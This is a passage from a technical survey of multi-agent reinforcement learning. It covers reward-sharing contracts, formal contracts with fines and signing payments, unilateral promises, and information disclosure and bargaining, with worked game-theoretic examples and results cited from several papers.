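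One agent can also commit to giving away a share of its reward without the other doing the same. If only A gives, B's expected utility is $1 + s + (2-s)x + (2s-1)y$, so B cooperates once $s$ exceeds one half. A receives none of B's reward, so it keeps defecting. A therefore earns 3 and passes on a little over half, which leaves each agent with about 1.5. Both do better than their outside option of 1, but welfare is 3, below the 4 they would reach if both cooperated.

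B could then do better by passing back slightly more than a quarter of its own reward, just enough to make A cooperate too. Welfare rises to 4, of which B gets about 2.5 and A still gets only 1.5. An agent that commits first may thus leave three quarters of the surplus to its partner, which is a good reason for the agents to sign one contract together.

### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) used thresholds like these to measure how difficult a social dilemma is. The self-interest level is the largest fraction of their own reward that all agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant. In the example game, this level is two thirds. A high level means the agents need only a small stake in one another's success.

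The level can fall quickly as a group grows. In a version of the example game for $n$ agents, a cooperator still gives up 1 but the others split the benefit of 2. If every agent keeps the same fraction of its reward and spreads the rest equally, the limit is $2/(n+1)$ by the formula of Willis and colleagues. Five agents can keep a third of their reward, ten can keep 18%, and a hundred can keep 2%. The level falls because each agent receives a smaller part of the benefit from another's cooperation, so it has less to offer in return.

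Equal shares are wasteful if agents mainly affect their neighbours. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next. Each agent can then pass a third of its reward to the agent whose cooperation it depends on, and keep two thirds however large the ring is. If every agent affects every other, but the effect halves with each step around the ring, an agent in a very large ring can keep a third and pass a third to each immediate neighbour. More distant agents cooperate because of the shares they receive from their own neighbours.

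Willis and colleagues find the smallest sufficient shares in any one-move game by treating each fraction $w_{ji}$ as an unknown. They require that cooperating leave every agent at least as well off as defecting, whatever the others choose. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, then maximises the smallest fraction kept by any agent. In one irregular game for three players, this raised the limit from 36% under equal shares to 49%. But the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents. Solving for seventeen agents took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each further agent roughly tripled the time.

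The program does not account for fairness. In one example, mutual cooperation earns one player 9 and the other 3, but the shares that secure cooperation can leave both with 6, and the first player could reasonably object to that.

Equal shares also don't determine which player takes which role. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which welfare is highest when exactly two cooperate. Sharing rewards equally gives all three an interest in that outcome, but it doesn't settle which one should defect. The players have to choose the defector in advance and set unequal shares to match. Each then keeps only three elevenths of its own reward.

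A further condition is that the contract divides costs as well as gains. It does in the example game, because an agent that cooperates loses some of the same reward that the agents share. Suppose instead that picking an apple uses fuel worth 0.15, which the picker's owner pays for separately. If five agents share equally, the picker keeps 0.2 of each apple and goes on picking, but if ten do, it keeps 0.1 and stops, although the apple is worth far more than the fuel.

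### Shares between agents that learn

Nobody can list every strategy in Harvest or Cleanup, so the linear program does not apply there. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, instead measured the level by training seven agents. They began with one agent and gradually added the others, each learning from its own reward. In Harvest, this produced agents that stripped the patches. The researchers then lowered the fraction of its reward that each agent kept in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each one, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

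In Harvest, total reward rose from 295 to 540 when agents kept 29% of their own reward instead of 33%. In Cleanup, it rose from 3,646 at 33% to 4,613 at 25%. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 29% and 33% for Harvest and between 25% and 29% for Cleanup. If the agents had pooled all reward equally, each would have kept 14% of its own. In a recorded run of Cleanup before sharing, three agents cleaned until apples appeared and then left the water. After sharing, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' harvest.

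These levels describe how much sharing it takes to undo selfish habits. Agents that had trained alone, and so had never competed for apples, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward, though they took longer.

Guo and colleagues also trained agents at several degrees of sharing. In their results below, an agent with a weight of 0.5 gets half as much reward for another agent's apple as for its own, and with a weight of 1 all rewards count equally.

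| Weight on another agent's reward | Return in Cleanup | Return in open Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

The two studies agree on Cleanup. Among seven agents, keeping 25% of one's reward also gives another agent's apple half the weight of one's own. They disagree on Harvest. Willis and colleagues found that a weight of about 0.4 was enough, while open Harvest needed a weight of 1. The maps and training methods differed, so a threshold from one version of a game may be a poor guide to another.

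Complete sharing did much worse than partial sharing in Cleanup, even though it gives all agents the same interests. The usual explanation is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action earned a reward. Under complete sharing, an agent that stands still gets the same reward as one that cleans, and its reward depends mostly on what others do. If all agents' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, an agent in a pool of ten needs about ten times as many trials to learn that picking an apple brings reward as one that keeps its own reward. Some agents may never learn to contribute, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that individual rewards can reduce this problem but risk pulling agents away from the common goal.

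Credit assignment could explain the Cleanup results, but neither study tested it separately from other explanations. It also cannot be the deciding factor in every environment, since complete sharing gave the best returns in open Harvest.

### Refusing, trading and selling shares

So far every agent has accepted the contract. In the two-player example game, a selfish agent would accept, because it gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. In larger groups, an agent can gain by staying out. Suppose there are ten agents, and each agent's cooperation produces a benefit of 2 that is split among the other nine. If all ten sign and cooperate, each gets 2. If only nine sign, the outsider gets 3 and the signers get about 1.8 each. The nine still prefer this to having no contract, so the outsider can rely on them to continue.

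Any group of six agents gains by signing a contract, but a group of five does not, so selfish agents might settle on a contract among six while the other four free-ride. A clause that cancels the contract unless all ten sign would remove the incentive to free-ride, because a single refusal would leave every agent with a reward of 1.

An agent may also refuse a contract because it expects its partner to cooperate without one. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, a game in which defecting is the better choice only if the other player cooperates. An agent that expects cooperation can get 4 by defecting, but only 3 under the contract.

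In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents would learn to share reward voluntarily. They used the example game with 3 subtracted from every payoff, so the two agents' payoffs total −4 if both defect and −2 if both cooperate. When the agents were forced to split all reward equally, they learned to cooperate. When they could choose at every move whether to share, and sharing happened only if both agreed, they learned to defect and not to share.

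Cooperation returned when the agents could trade lasting shares in each other's reward, in blocks of 50% or 10%. Both agents had to agree to each trade. With either block size, they eventually reached a total of −2. With 50% blocks, they first fell into mutual defection and took a long time to leave it. With 10% blocks, they cooperated reliably when each held about 40% of its own reward and 60% of the other's, so each had passed on well over the one third needed in theory.

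The likely reason is that a share, once traded, stays in force. An agent that decides at each move whether to share can refuse when it defects, but one that has traded away half its reward needs its partner's consent to get it back. The comparison is imperfect, however, because games with trading ran for 40 steps and the others for 5.

Kölle and colleagues also tried a small version of Cleanup in which one agent started in the river and the other near the apples. Before each game, each agent named the fraction of its own reward that it wanted to keep, and the higher fraction applied to both, so either could block sharing by naming 100%. The agents learned to divide the work, but their joint reward reached only about 11, and it was unclear whether it would stay there. In these markets, agents could only swap equal shares with each other, not sell them for reward.

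Selling stakes to outsiders would create a new risk. Suppose A and B each hold 40% of the other's reward and both cooperate, so that A's stake in B pays 0.8 per round. A third agent that judges the stake by its past returns might pay 0.8 to hold it for one round. A then no longer gains from B's reward, so it defects, while B still holds its stake in A and keeps cooperating. A gets 60% of its reward of 3 plus the sale price, a total of 2.6 instead of 2. The buyer gets nothing because B's reward is 0. A buyer that foresaw the defection would refuse to pay, but a learning agent estimates value from past rewards, which came from rounds when A still had a reason to cooperate. A contract could prevent this by banning resale or by requiring B's consent.

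## Payments that depend on what agents do

Reward shares encourage cooperation only by giving agents a stake in one another's success, and in a group of a hundred, each agent had to give away 98% of its reward. A conditional payment can target defection directly. If every defector in that group pays a fine of slightly more than 1, split among the others, each agent does better by cooperating. The same fine works in a group of any size, and nobody pays it if everyone cooperates.

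### The procedure

Haupt and colleagues add such payments to a Markov game. Their formal contract is a function that gives each agent $i$ an amount $c^i(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and every combination $a$ of the agents' actions. The amounts can be negative, and they always add up to zero:

$$\sum_i c^i(s,a) = 0.$$

Signing changes agent $i$'s reward from $r^i$ to $r^i + c^i$. A contract can also include signing payments, which pass between the agents once, when it takes effect. The game then runs as follows:

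1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from the contract space.
2. Every other agent accepts or refuses it.
3. If all accept, the agents exchange the signing payments and play with the altered rewards. A single refusal voids the contract, and they play with the original rewards.

In the example game, suppose A proposes the earlier contract, in which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

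| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, as it is with any fine above 1. Both agents cooperate and get 2, so B gains by signing.

But A can also ask for a signing payment of 1 from B. This payment does not depend on anyone's actions, so it does not change either agent's incentive to cooperate. A then ends up with 3 and B with 1, which is B's outside option, so A gets the whole surplus of 2.

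### Why every equilibrium reaches the highest welfare

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Haupt and colleagues prove a theorem about Markov games in which all agents observe the full state and rewards are bounded. If the contract space is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible welfare. The proof generalises what A did above. Here $W^*$ is the highest welfare, $V^i$ is agent $i$'s outside option, and agent 1 is the proposer.

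The proof starts with a limit on what agent 1 can get. Every other agent can refuse, so it must end up with at least $V^i$. Payments move reward around without creating any, so the total is at most $W^*$. Agent 1 therefore gets at most

$$W^* - \sum_{i \neq 1} V^i,$$

which is $4 - 1 = 3$ in the example game.

The paper then gives a contract that reaches this limit. It starts from a plan that achieves $W^*$ and names one action for each agent in every state. An agent that takes any other action pays a fine, which the others split. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, an agent's total discounted reward lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that departs from the plan while the others follow it could gain up to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the fine has to be larger than that. The paper sets the fine at half this amount, which can be too small, but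 raising it does not affect the rest of the proof.

Several agents might also depart from the plan in equilibrium and collect one another's fines. With $n$ agents, a fine above $2nR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ rules this out. An agent can avoid fines by keeping to the plan, so no agent's equilibrium payoff is below $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which limits how much the others can collect.

The signing payments then move the surplus to agent 1, bringing its payoff up to its limit. Each other agent pays agent 1 the difference between what it earns under the plan and its outside option, so it ends up with $V^i$. For some agents this difference is negative. For example, a full-time cleaner in Cleanup picks no apples, so agent 1 would have to pay it to sign.

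This leaves the other agents indifferent between signing and refusing, so the proof has to show that they sign. Suppose an equilibrium had welfare below $W^*$. Agent 1 would then get less than its limit, because the others still get at least $V^i$. It could instead offer the contract above with each signing payment slightly reduced. All the others would gain by signing, and agent 1 would get almost its limit, which is more than it had before, so no such equilibrium exists. In the example game, if B refused to pay exactly 1, A would have no best offer, because it could always ask for an amount closer to 1, such as 0.999 instead of 0.99.

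The argument gives each agent a single outside option, so the outcome after a refusal must be the same whichever contract the agent refused. Suppose a game has two equilibria without a contract, one that gives A 2 and B 1 and another that gives A 1 and B 2, while the highest possible welfare is 3.5. If refusing an offer always leads to the equilibrium that favours B, B will sign only for 2 or more, which leaves A at most 1.5. If making no offer leads to the equilibrium that favours A, A will make no offer and get 2, and welfare will remain at 3. The example game avoids this problem because mutual defection is its only equilibrium.

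The theorem covers equilibria but not how learners move towards them. Haupt and colleagues developed a separate training method, MOCA, for that.

### Voting on a contract

A contract that benefits everyone will be signed if there is only one responder, because that responder's answer decides the outcome, but it may not be signed if several responders vote at the same time. If each expects another to refuse, its own vote makes no difference, so refusing is as good as accepting. Everyone refusing is then an equilibrium, however good the offer. The proof rules this out by assuming that each agent votes as if its own vote were decisive. Having the agents answer one after another would also rule it out, since the last agent decides the outcome whenever all the others have accepted.

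This explains an apparent conflict with the result of Tewolde and colleagues. In their version, every agent proposes a contract, and then each agent approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, but it takes effect only if every agent, including its proposer, accepts it. They prove that any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In their proof, all agents propose a contract under which an agent that plays its part in that outcome collects a large amount from each of the others. If that amount is 1.5, the table is the same as with the fine above.

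Tewolde and colleagues point out that rejecting the contract and defecting is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because neither agent gains by accepting the winning proposal if it expects the other to reject it. This is compatible with the result of Haupt and colleagues because, under their voting rules, A cannot vote against its own offer, so B's answer always decides the outcome.

The bad equilibrium is not very stable when agents learn. Suppose A accepts the contract with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, and both cooperate once it is in force. A's expected reward is then $1 + pq$. Its slope in $p$ is $q$, so A learns to accept more often as long as B sometimes accepts, but this learning is slow if both probabilities start near zero.

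Having more than one proposer causes a different problem. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* includes an example in which two proposers can end up at an inefficient equilibrium. This can happen under a simple rule where each agent proposes a contract and contracts take effect only if they match. Suppose A proposes a contract that gives A 3 and B 1, while B proposes the reverse. The contracts don't match, so both agents defect and each gets 1. If A switched to B's contract, A would still get 1, and the same is true for B, so neither gains by changing its proposal.

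### Who gets the surplus

A single proposer prevents this deadlock because the other agents can only accept or refuse, but it can also make the outcome less fair. Tewolde and colleagues observe that the contract rules that exclude inefficient outcomes can divide welfare very unequally.

Choosing the proposer at random would give both agents in the example game an expected reward of 2, although in each game one agent would still get 3 and the other 1. Banning signing payments would not prevent this unequal split, because A could put the payment into the conditions of the contract. For example, the contract might require B to pay A 1 whenever both cooperate and set the fine for a lone defector at 2.5. Cooperation would still be dominant, and A would again get 3 and B 1.

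A narrower contract space can prevent this. If the agents can only choose the size of a fine that applies equally to both, mutual cooperation gives each a payoff of 2. But in less symmetric games, the best outcome may leave one agent worse off than it would be without a contract. The contract must then treat the agents differently for both to sign it.

*Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* describes a laboratory game in which one person could offer another a payment to avoid a costly conflict. In equilibrium, binding offers strongly favour the proposer, and responders accept them. In the experiment, the offers divided the surplus more equally than predicted, and 30% of responders rejected binding offers.

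A learning agent may also refuse a contract that leaves it with nothing extra, because it gets no training signal towards signing. If B signs with probability $q$ and gains $m$ by signing, its expected reward is $1 + qm$, which has slope $m$ in $q$. At the predicted signing payment, $m$ is zero, so B's expected reward is the same however often it signs. A proposer that learns from refusals would therefore have to offer enough to make $m$ positive. The smaller $m$ is, the longer B takes to learn to accept.

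### What the contract has to observe

The fines work only if the contract can identify an agent that departs from the plan. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* calls this condition detectable deviations. It is easy to satisfy under full observation, because a single controller that saw the full state and directed every agent could reach $W^*$ without randomising. The plan can therefore name one action for each agent, and any other action is a deviation.

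To base payments on what agents do, a contract needs only a signal that separates the planned action from the others, not a complete record of the game. In Harvest, for example, the signal might be whether an agent picked an apple with too few other apples nearby.

Partial observation makes deviations harder to define as well as to detect. In Cleanup, an agent near the water should clean when there is waste but may do better to pick apples when there is none. If the contract has no access to the state of the water, it cannot distinguish an agent that left the river as planned from one that deviated.

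The signal also has to show *who* deviated. If it shows only that the harvest was smaller than planned, the contract cannot fine everyone, because its payments must add up to zero and someone has to receive the fines. Agreements to divide work have this problem when effort is hidden.

Occasional mistakes by the monitor matter less. Suppose a monitor in the example game reports 80% of defections but also wrongly reports 10% of cooperative acts. With a fine of $\theta$, an agent then pays $0.7\theta$ more on average if it defects than if it cooperates, so any fine above about 1.43 still makes cooperation worthwhile. Some cooperators pay undeserved fines, but the other agent receives them, so welfare does not fall.

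### Whether agents can pay

The general proof uses a fine of $2nR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is far larger than most games need. In the example game, the largest reward is 3 and there is no future to discount, so the fine is 12, although any fine above 1 works. In Cleanup, with five agents, at most one apple per agent per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the fine is 1,000 apples.

Even so, a contract can fail if agents cannot pay enough. With fines capped at 0.8 in the example game, A's expected reward is

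$$1 - 0.2x + 1.2y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are again the probabilities that A and B cooperate. A still gains by lowering $x$, so selfish learners end up defecting just as they would without a contract. A fine that covers 80% of the cost of cooperating slows this process but does not secure 80% of the cooperation.

Signing payments can raise the same problem at the start of the game. If B can afford a payment of 1 only after it has cooperated and collected its reward, the contract would have to postpone the payment.

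### Promises without consent

In formal contracting, nobody's rewards change unless everyone agrees. A simpler procedure lets each agent commit to payments on its own, for example by promising its partner 1.5 for cooperating. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied this procedure, in which all agents make binding promises at the same time, see each other's promises, and then play. They show that the outcome is often inefficient, although Coase's argument suggests that such agents should bargain their way to an efficient one.

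Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma about a shared good. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3, but contributing a unit costs an agent 5.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents have made promises that lead them to contribute. A can instead stop contributing and pay B slightly more than 1 to contribute alone. The payment covers B's loss of 1 and leaves A with almost 3. If B's promises would prevent this, A can cancel them by promising the same amounts back. B can do the same, so each agent can secure almost 3. Mutual contribution yields only 4 in total, so at least one agent would gain by changing its promises, and no fixed pair of promises that leads both to contribute is an equilibrium.

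Tewolde and colleagues summarise this result by saying that unilateral promises do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether this holds depends on the payoffs, and the example game is a borderline case. In that game, an agent that defects and pays its partner 1 to cooperate gets $3 - 1 = 2$, the same as under mutual cooperation. If both agents promise to pay exactly 1 for cooperation, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But each agent is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so learning does not favour either action.

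Promises of 1.5 would give learners a reason to cooperate, but each agent has an incentive to reduce its own promise. If A promises only 1.1, B still cooperates, because it gets 1.6 by cooperating and would get 1.5 by defecting. A then gets 2.4 instead of 2. An agreed contract prevents this because A cannot change its own promise alone. It would have to propose a new contract, which B could refuse.

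An agent can use a promise as a threat. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. Their payoffs are as follows.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

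Welfare is highest when only driver 1 swerves, but driver 1 can promise driver 2 a payment of 20 in exactly that case. Going straight is then better for driver 1 whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1, welfare falls from 3 to 2, and driver 1 never pays the 20. Driver 2 could prevent this if it were able to refuse the promise.

Consent also affects whether a wider choice of contracts helps. Economists before Jackson and Wilkie had found efficient equilibria in games where agents could only promise to match one another's contributions to a shared good. Jackson and Wilkie show that efficiency can disappear when agents can make a wider range of promises, because some of the added promises let them manipulate the game. The theorem for formal contracting relies on a wide choice of contracts, but the other agents can veto contracts that would harm them.

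In *Efficient equilibrium side contracts*, Yamada (2003) later let agents make binding offers about which payments they would accept as well as which they would make. If these contracts depend on one another, any actions that maximise the total payoff can occur in equilibrium. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, Yamada (2005) found that in two-player games, promises made in turn support a certain type of efficiency better than promises made simultaneously.

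### Promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues restore efficiency by letting agents build up their promises gradually. They illustrate the method with a game in which two agents each choose between two actions, here called staying and moving. If both stay, each gets 0, and if both move, one gets 10 and the other −3. If only one moves, each gets −2. Without payments, the only equilibrium is for both to stay.

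Agent 1 could promise to pay agent 2 for moving, but would have no reason to pay more than necessary. Once agent 1 moves, agent 2 gets −2 by staying, so a payment of 1 is enough to make it willing to move too. Agent 2 would then get −2, worse than the 0 it got before agent 1 could make promises.

One remedy is a "rollback" vote after the promises are made, which lets any agent void all of them. The agents can then reach payoffs of 4 and 3, for example. Agent 1 promises to pay 6 if both move, and if it promises anything else, the agents void the promises and stay. But Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because an agent can rarely cancel binding contracts that others have made.

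In their own procedure, each agent can promise only a small amount per outcome in each round. The promises are public and binding, and another round follows only if every agent agrees. With a cap of 1 per round, agent 1 promises one more unit in each of six rounds, and the payoffs from moving change from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. If agent 1 deviates in any round, agent 2 ends the process, and both stay and get 0. This threat is credible because the promises in a single round are too small to stop mutual staying from being an equilibrium.

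Their main theorem applies to almost any equilibrium of the original game, provided that a similar equilibrium remains after small changes in the payoffs. For any division of the highest possible welfare that gives every agent more than it gets at that equilibrium, there is a cap on the promises for which a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the gradual procedure produces that division. In the example game, A and B could end up with 2 each, or with 2.9 and 1.1.

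Without this requirement, an agent might destroy the original equilibrium in one round. In one example game, two agents get 5 each at an equilibrium and could get 6 each at another outcome. But the equilibrium depends on a tie, so agent 1 can remove it with arbitrarily small promises and then stop the process. The agents end up with 9 and 2.

This theorem shows that good equilibria exist but, unlike the theorem of Haupt and colleagues, does not rule out bad ones. The agents must also choose among many possible divisions. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split of the surplus, and argue that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives align.

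That is less reassuring for agents that learn by trial and error. The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks, and it grows with the number of agents, the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. A promise in an early round benefits the agent only if every later round goes to plan, so a learner would have trouble working out which promises are worth making.

Geffner and colleagues also consider agents that can promise only to destroy their own reward. These agents can still reach any outcome that is better for all of them than an equilibrium of the original game. In the example game, each would gradually commit to destroying slightly more than 1 if it defected against a cooperator. Mutual cooperation would then be an equilibrium, and neither would have to destroy anything.

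Deterring defection therefore requires only that agents can lose reward, but to compensate an agent, others must transfer reward that it can use. Tewolde and colleagues note that such transfers are often impossible, for instance when an item matters much more to its current owner than to anyone else. Promises to destroy reward could not persuade agent 2 to make a move with a payoff of −3, or compensate a full-time cleaner in Cleanup.

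## Agreements to share information

Agents can gain from sharing information even if they don't transfer any reward. But an agent with useful information often cares what the receiver does with it, and may then prefer to lie or keep quiet.

### What agents can share

Learning agents can share five kinds of information, and each affects the receiver differently:

- Observations change the receiver's beliefs about the state, such as how dirty the water is in Cleanup.
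- Intentions change what the receiver expects others to do. In the Stag Hunt, a believable announcement can bring both agents to the better equilibrium, but in the example game it changes nothing, because defecting is always better.
- Private preferences change the offers that the receiver makes or accepts.
- Experience, meaning records of past observations, actions and rewards, changes what the receiver learns, and the effect lasts after the link has ended.
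- Model parameters, the numbers that determine a policy, let the receiver copy the sender's policy or predict what it will do.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), agents can make their intentions binding. At each step, every agent proposes its own action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals, but if any agent declines, all choose freely. An agent reveals only its plan for the current state, and this is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

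### Cheap talk, disclosure and commitment

The value of a report depends on what stops the sender from lying. In cheap talk, the sender can say anything without a direct penalty. Under verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Under a signalling commitment, which economists study as "Bayesian persuasion", the sender chooses a rule for its reports before it learns the state, and the rule may include lies. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states that the sender must also tell the receiver the rule honestly and then follow it.

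One example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the environment is in state A with probability 0.3 and state B with probability 0.7. Only the sender sees the state. The receiver picks A or B and earns 1 if its choice matches the state. The sender earns 0.2 whenever the receiver picks A, whatever the state.

The sender wants the receiver to pick A in both states. With cheap talk, if some message made that choice more likely, the sender would always send it, so it would carry no information. The receiver therefore ignores all messages and picks B, which earns the receiver 0.7 on average and the sender nothing.

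Now suppose the sender commits to report "A" whenever the state is A, and also with probability $q$ when the state is B. A report of "A" is then true with overall probability 0.3 and false with probability $0.7q$. The receiver gains by following it, or at least loses nothing, if

$$0.3 \geq 0.7q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q \leq \tfrac{3}{7}.$$

This is an obedience constraint, which requires that the receiver have no reason to ignore the report. At $q = 3/7$, the sender reports "A" with probability 0.6 and earns $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. No reporting rule can earn the sender more. The receiver picks A only when A is at least as likely as B, so it picks A wrongly no more often than it picks A rightly. It picks A rightly with probability at most 0.3, so it picks A with probability at most 0.6 overall. The receiver is right whenever the state is A, which has probability 0.3, and whenever it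 hears "B", which has probability 0.4. It therefore earns 0.7, the same as without the report, and the sender gets the whole benefit of the information.

Under verifiable disclosure, the sender proves the state whenever it is A, so the receiver can infer from silence that the state is B. The receiver always matches the state and earns 1, while the sender earns $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. The sender would do better if it could commit to sometimes lying.

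### Paying for the truth

Sharing reward can make even cheap talk truthful. Suppose the receiver believes the sender's reports and passes it a fraction $s$ of its reward. In state A, the sender earns $0.2 + s$ by telling the truth and nothing by lying. In state B, it earns $s$ by telling the truth and 0.2 by lying, because the receiver then picks A and has no reward to share. The sender is therefore truthful in both states if $s$ exceeds 0.2.

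With a share just above 0.2, the receiver always earns 1 and keeps about 0.8. The sender gets about 0.26, of which about 0.2 comes from the share and 0.06 from the times when the state is A. Both do better than with cheap talk alone. The receiver would accept any share below 0.3, since it could get 0.7 without a contract.

The share thus gives the sender a stake in the receiver's being right, but the receiver benefits from the contract only if the information is useful enough to make up for the reward it gives up. A receiver that gave up a fifth of its reward and heard nothing useful would keep $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, less than it would earn without a contract. This can happen because ignoring messages is still an equilibrium under the share. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender earns the same whatever it sends, and if the messages are random, the receiver should ignore them.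 Learners that start with random messages can get stuck in this equilibrium.

A conditional payment would cost the receiver less. The sender needs a reward only for reporting state B truthfully, so the receiver could pay it just over 0.2 for each correct report of "B". State B occurs 70% of the time, so the average cost would be about 0.14. But the payment has to depend on the report being correct. If every report of "B" earned 0.21, the sender would also report "B" in state A, where the truth earns it only 0.2.

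| Arrangement | Receiver | Sender | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Sender's best committed rule | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Verifiable disclosure | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Cheap talk with a share just over 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| Cheap talk with payment for correct reports of "B" | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.06 |

### Learning to send and to listen

Learners have to find a signalling rule by trial and error. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a sender and a receiver on a standard example in which a professor recommends students to a recruiter. A third of the students are strong, and only the professor can tell which. The professor sends the recruiter a 0 or a 1 for each student. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one and gets 0 for not hiring. The professor earns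 1 for every hire.

Without information, the recruiter hires nobody, and both the recruiter and the professor earn 0. If the professor writes honest letters, each earns 1/3. The professor earns the most, almost 2/3, by recommending every strong student and slightly fewer than half of the weak ones, which leaves the recruiter with almost nothing.

Each of these outcomes appeared under a different training method, with at least 15 runs per method. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, both agents ended up earning 0. DIAL, a method designed for fully cooperative agents, passes the receiver's learning signal back to the sender, and it produced honest letters. Lin and colleagues added their own version of the obedience constraint to the professor's training, which penalises a message if the recruiter would do better to respond as though it had received a different one. With this penalty, the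 professor learned the rule that earns it about 2/3.

The second test had the agents communicate over many steps. On a three-by-three or five-by-five grid, the sender gains when the receiver reaches a red apple, but the receiver gains only from a green one. The sender sees both apples. Only the receiver can move, and it sees only its own position. In this test the sender also needed a "signaling gradient", which accounts for how the receiver's choice responds to the message. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more for itself.

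Leaving out the receiver's action doesn't bias the sender's ordinary gradient while the receiver's policy stays fixed, because the average reward after each message already reflects how the receiver responds. Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that it does, but the extra term they use to account for the action may instead help by giving the sender a clearer learning signal.

The penalty seems to serve much the same purpose as a commitment, although they present their method as a way to do without the commitment assumption. It keeps the professor's letters useful enough for the recruiter to follow. Without it, when the professor learned from its own reward alone, the result was no hires. When they required the letters to leave the recruiter a larger gain, the professor became more honest. Once training ends, a frozen professor cannot change its rule, so a recruiter can learn to rely on it. A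 professor that went on learning without the penalty would have an incentive to recommend more weak students, until the recruiter stopped listening.

The method also requires the sender to see the receiver's policy during training. Lin and colleagues expect the trained sender to persuade any rational receiver, but the message 1 came to mean a strong student in some runs and a weak one in others. A recruiter from one run could therefore mistake another professor's strong students for weak ones, and weak ones for strong. Agents that learn their codes separately would first have to agree on what the messages mean.

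### Bargaining over the signalling rule

The professor can take nearly everything only because the professor chooses the rule and the recruiter accepts any rule that leaves it slightly better off. But a recruiter that will deal with the professor again could refuse to hire anyone until the letters improve. The 2025 work by Lin and colleagues therefore treats the choice of a signalling rule as a negotiation in which the receiver can also commit. The receiver's outside option is to ignore the sender.

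In the example with states A and B, equal bargaining would lead to honesty. Let $x = 0.7q$ be the overall probability of a false report of "A". Compared with cheap talk, the receiver gains $0.3 - x$ and the sender gains $0.2(0.3 + x)$. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to pick a fair agreement, maximises the product of the two gains:

$$(0.3 - x) \times 0.2(0.3 + x) = 0.2(0.09 - x^2).$$

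The product is largest at $x = 0$, where the sender never lies. The same calculation for the professor and the recruiter gives honest letters and 1/3 each.

The 2025 study tested whether the power to propose matters by using language models as players, instructed to be rational and self-interested. It ran each of 87 settings 12 times. The researchers first tested five models on the 62 settings with known theoretical answers. The answers from two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, correlated with theory at 0.89 and 0.85. The study dropped the other three models, whose correlations were at most 0.49.

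In repeated persuasion, the o3 proposer got 0.66 out of a possible 0.67 when the same agent made every proposal. When the agents switched roles after each refusal, the final proposer averaged 0.49. An honest agreement would have given it 0.33, so taking turns made the results fairer but not fully honest. Results varied widely around 0.49, and a mix of about six honest deals and six one-sided ones would produce both that average and that spread.

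These results support the claim that much of a sender's advantage comes from proposing first. But they are evidence about reasoning more than learning, because the models did not train on their payoffs and their training data probably included bargaining theory.

### Disclosure on condition

An agent may be unable to reveal a helpful fact without also revealing a dangerous one. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers country 2 part of a disputed territory, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong or weak.

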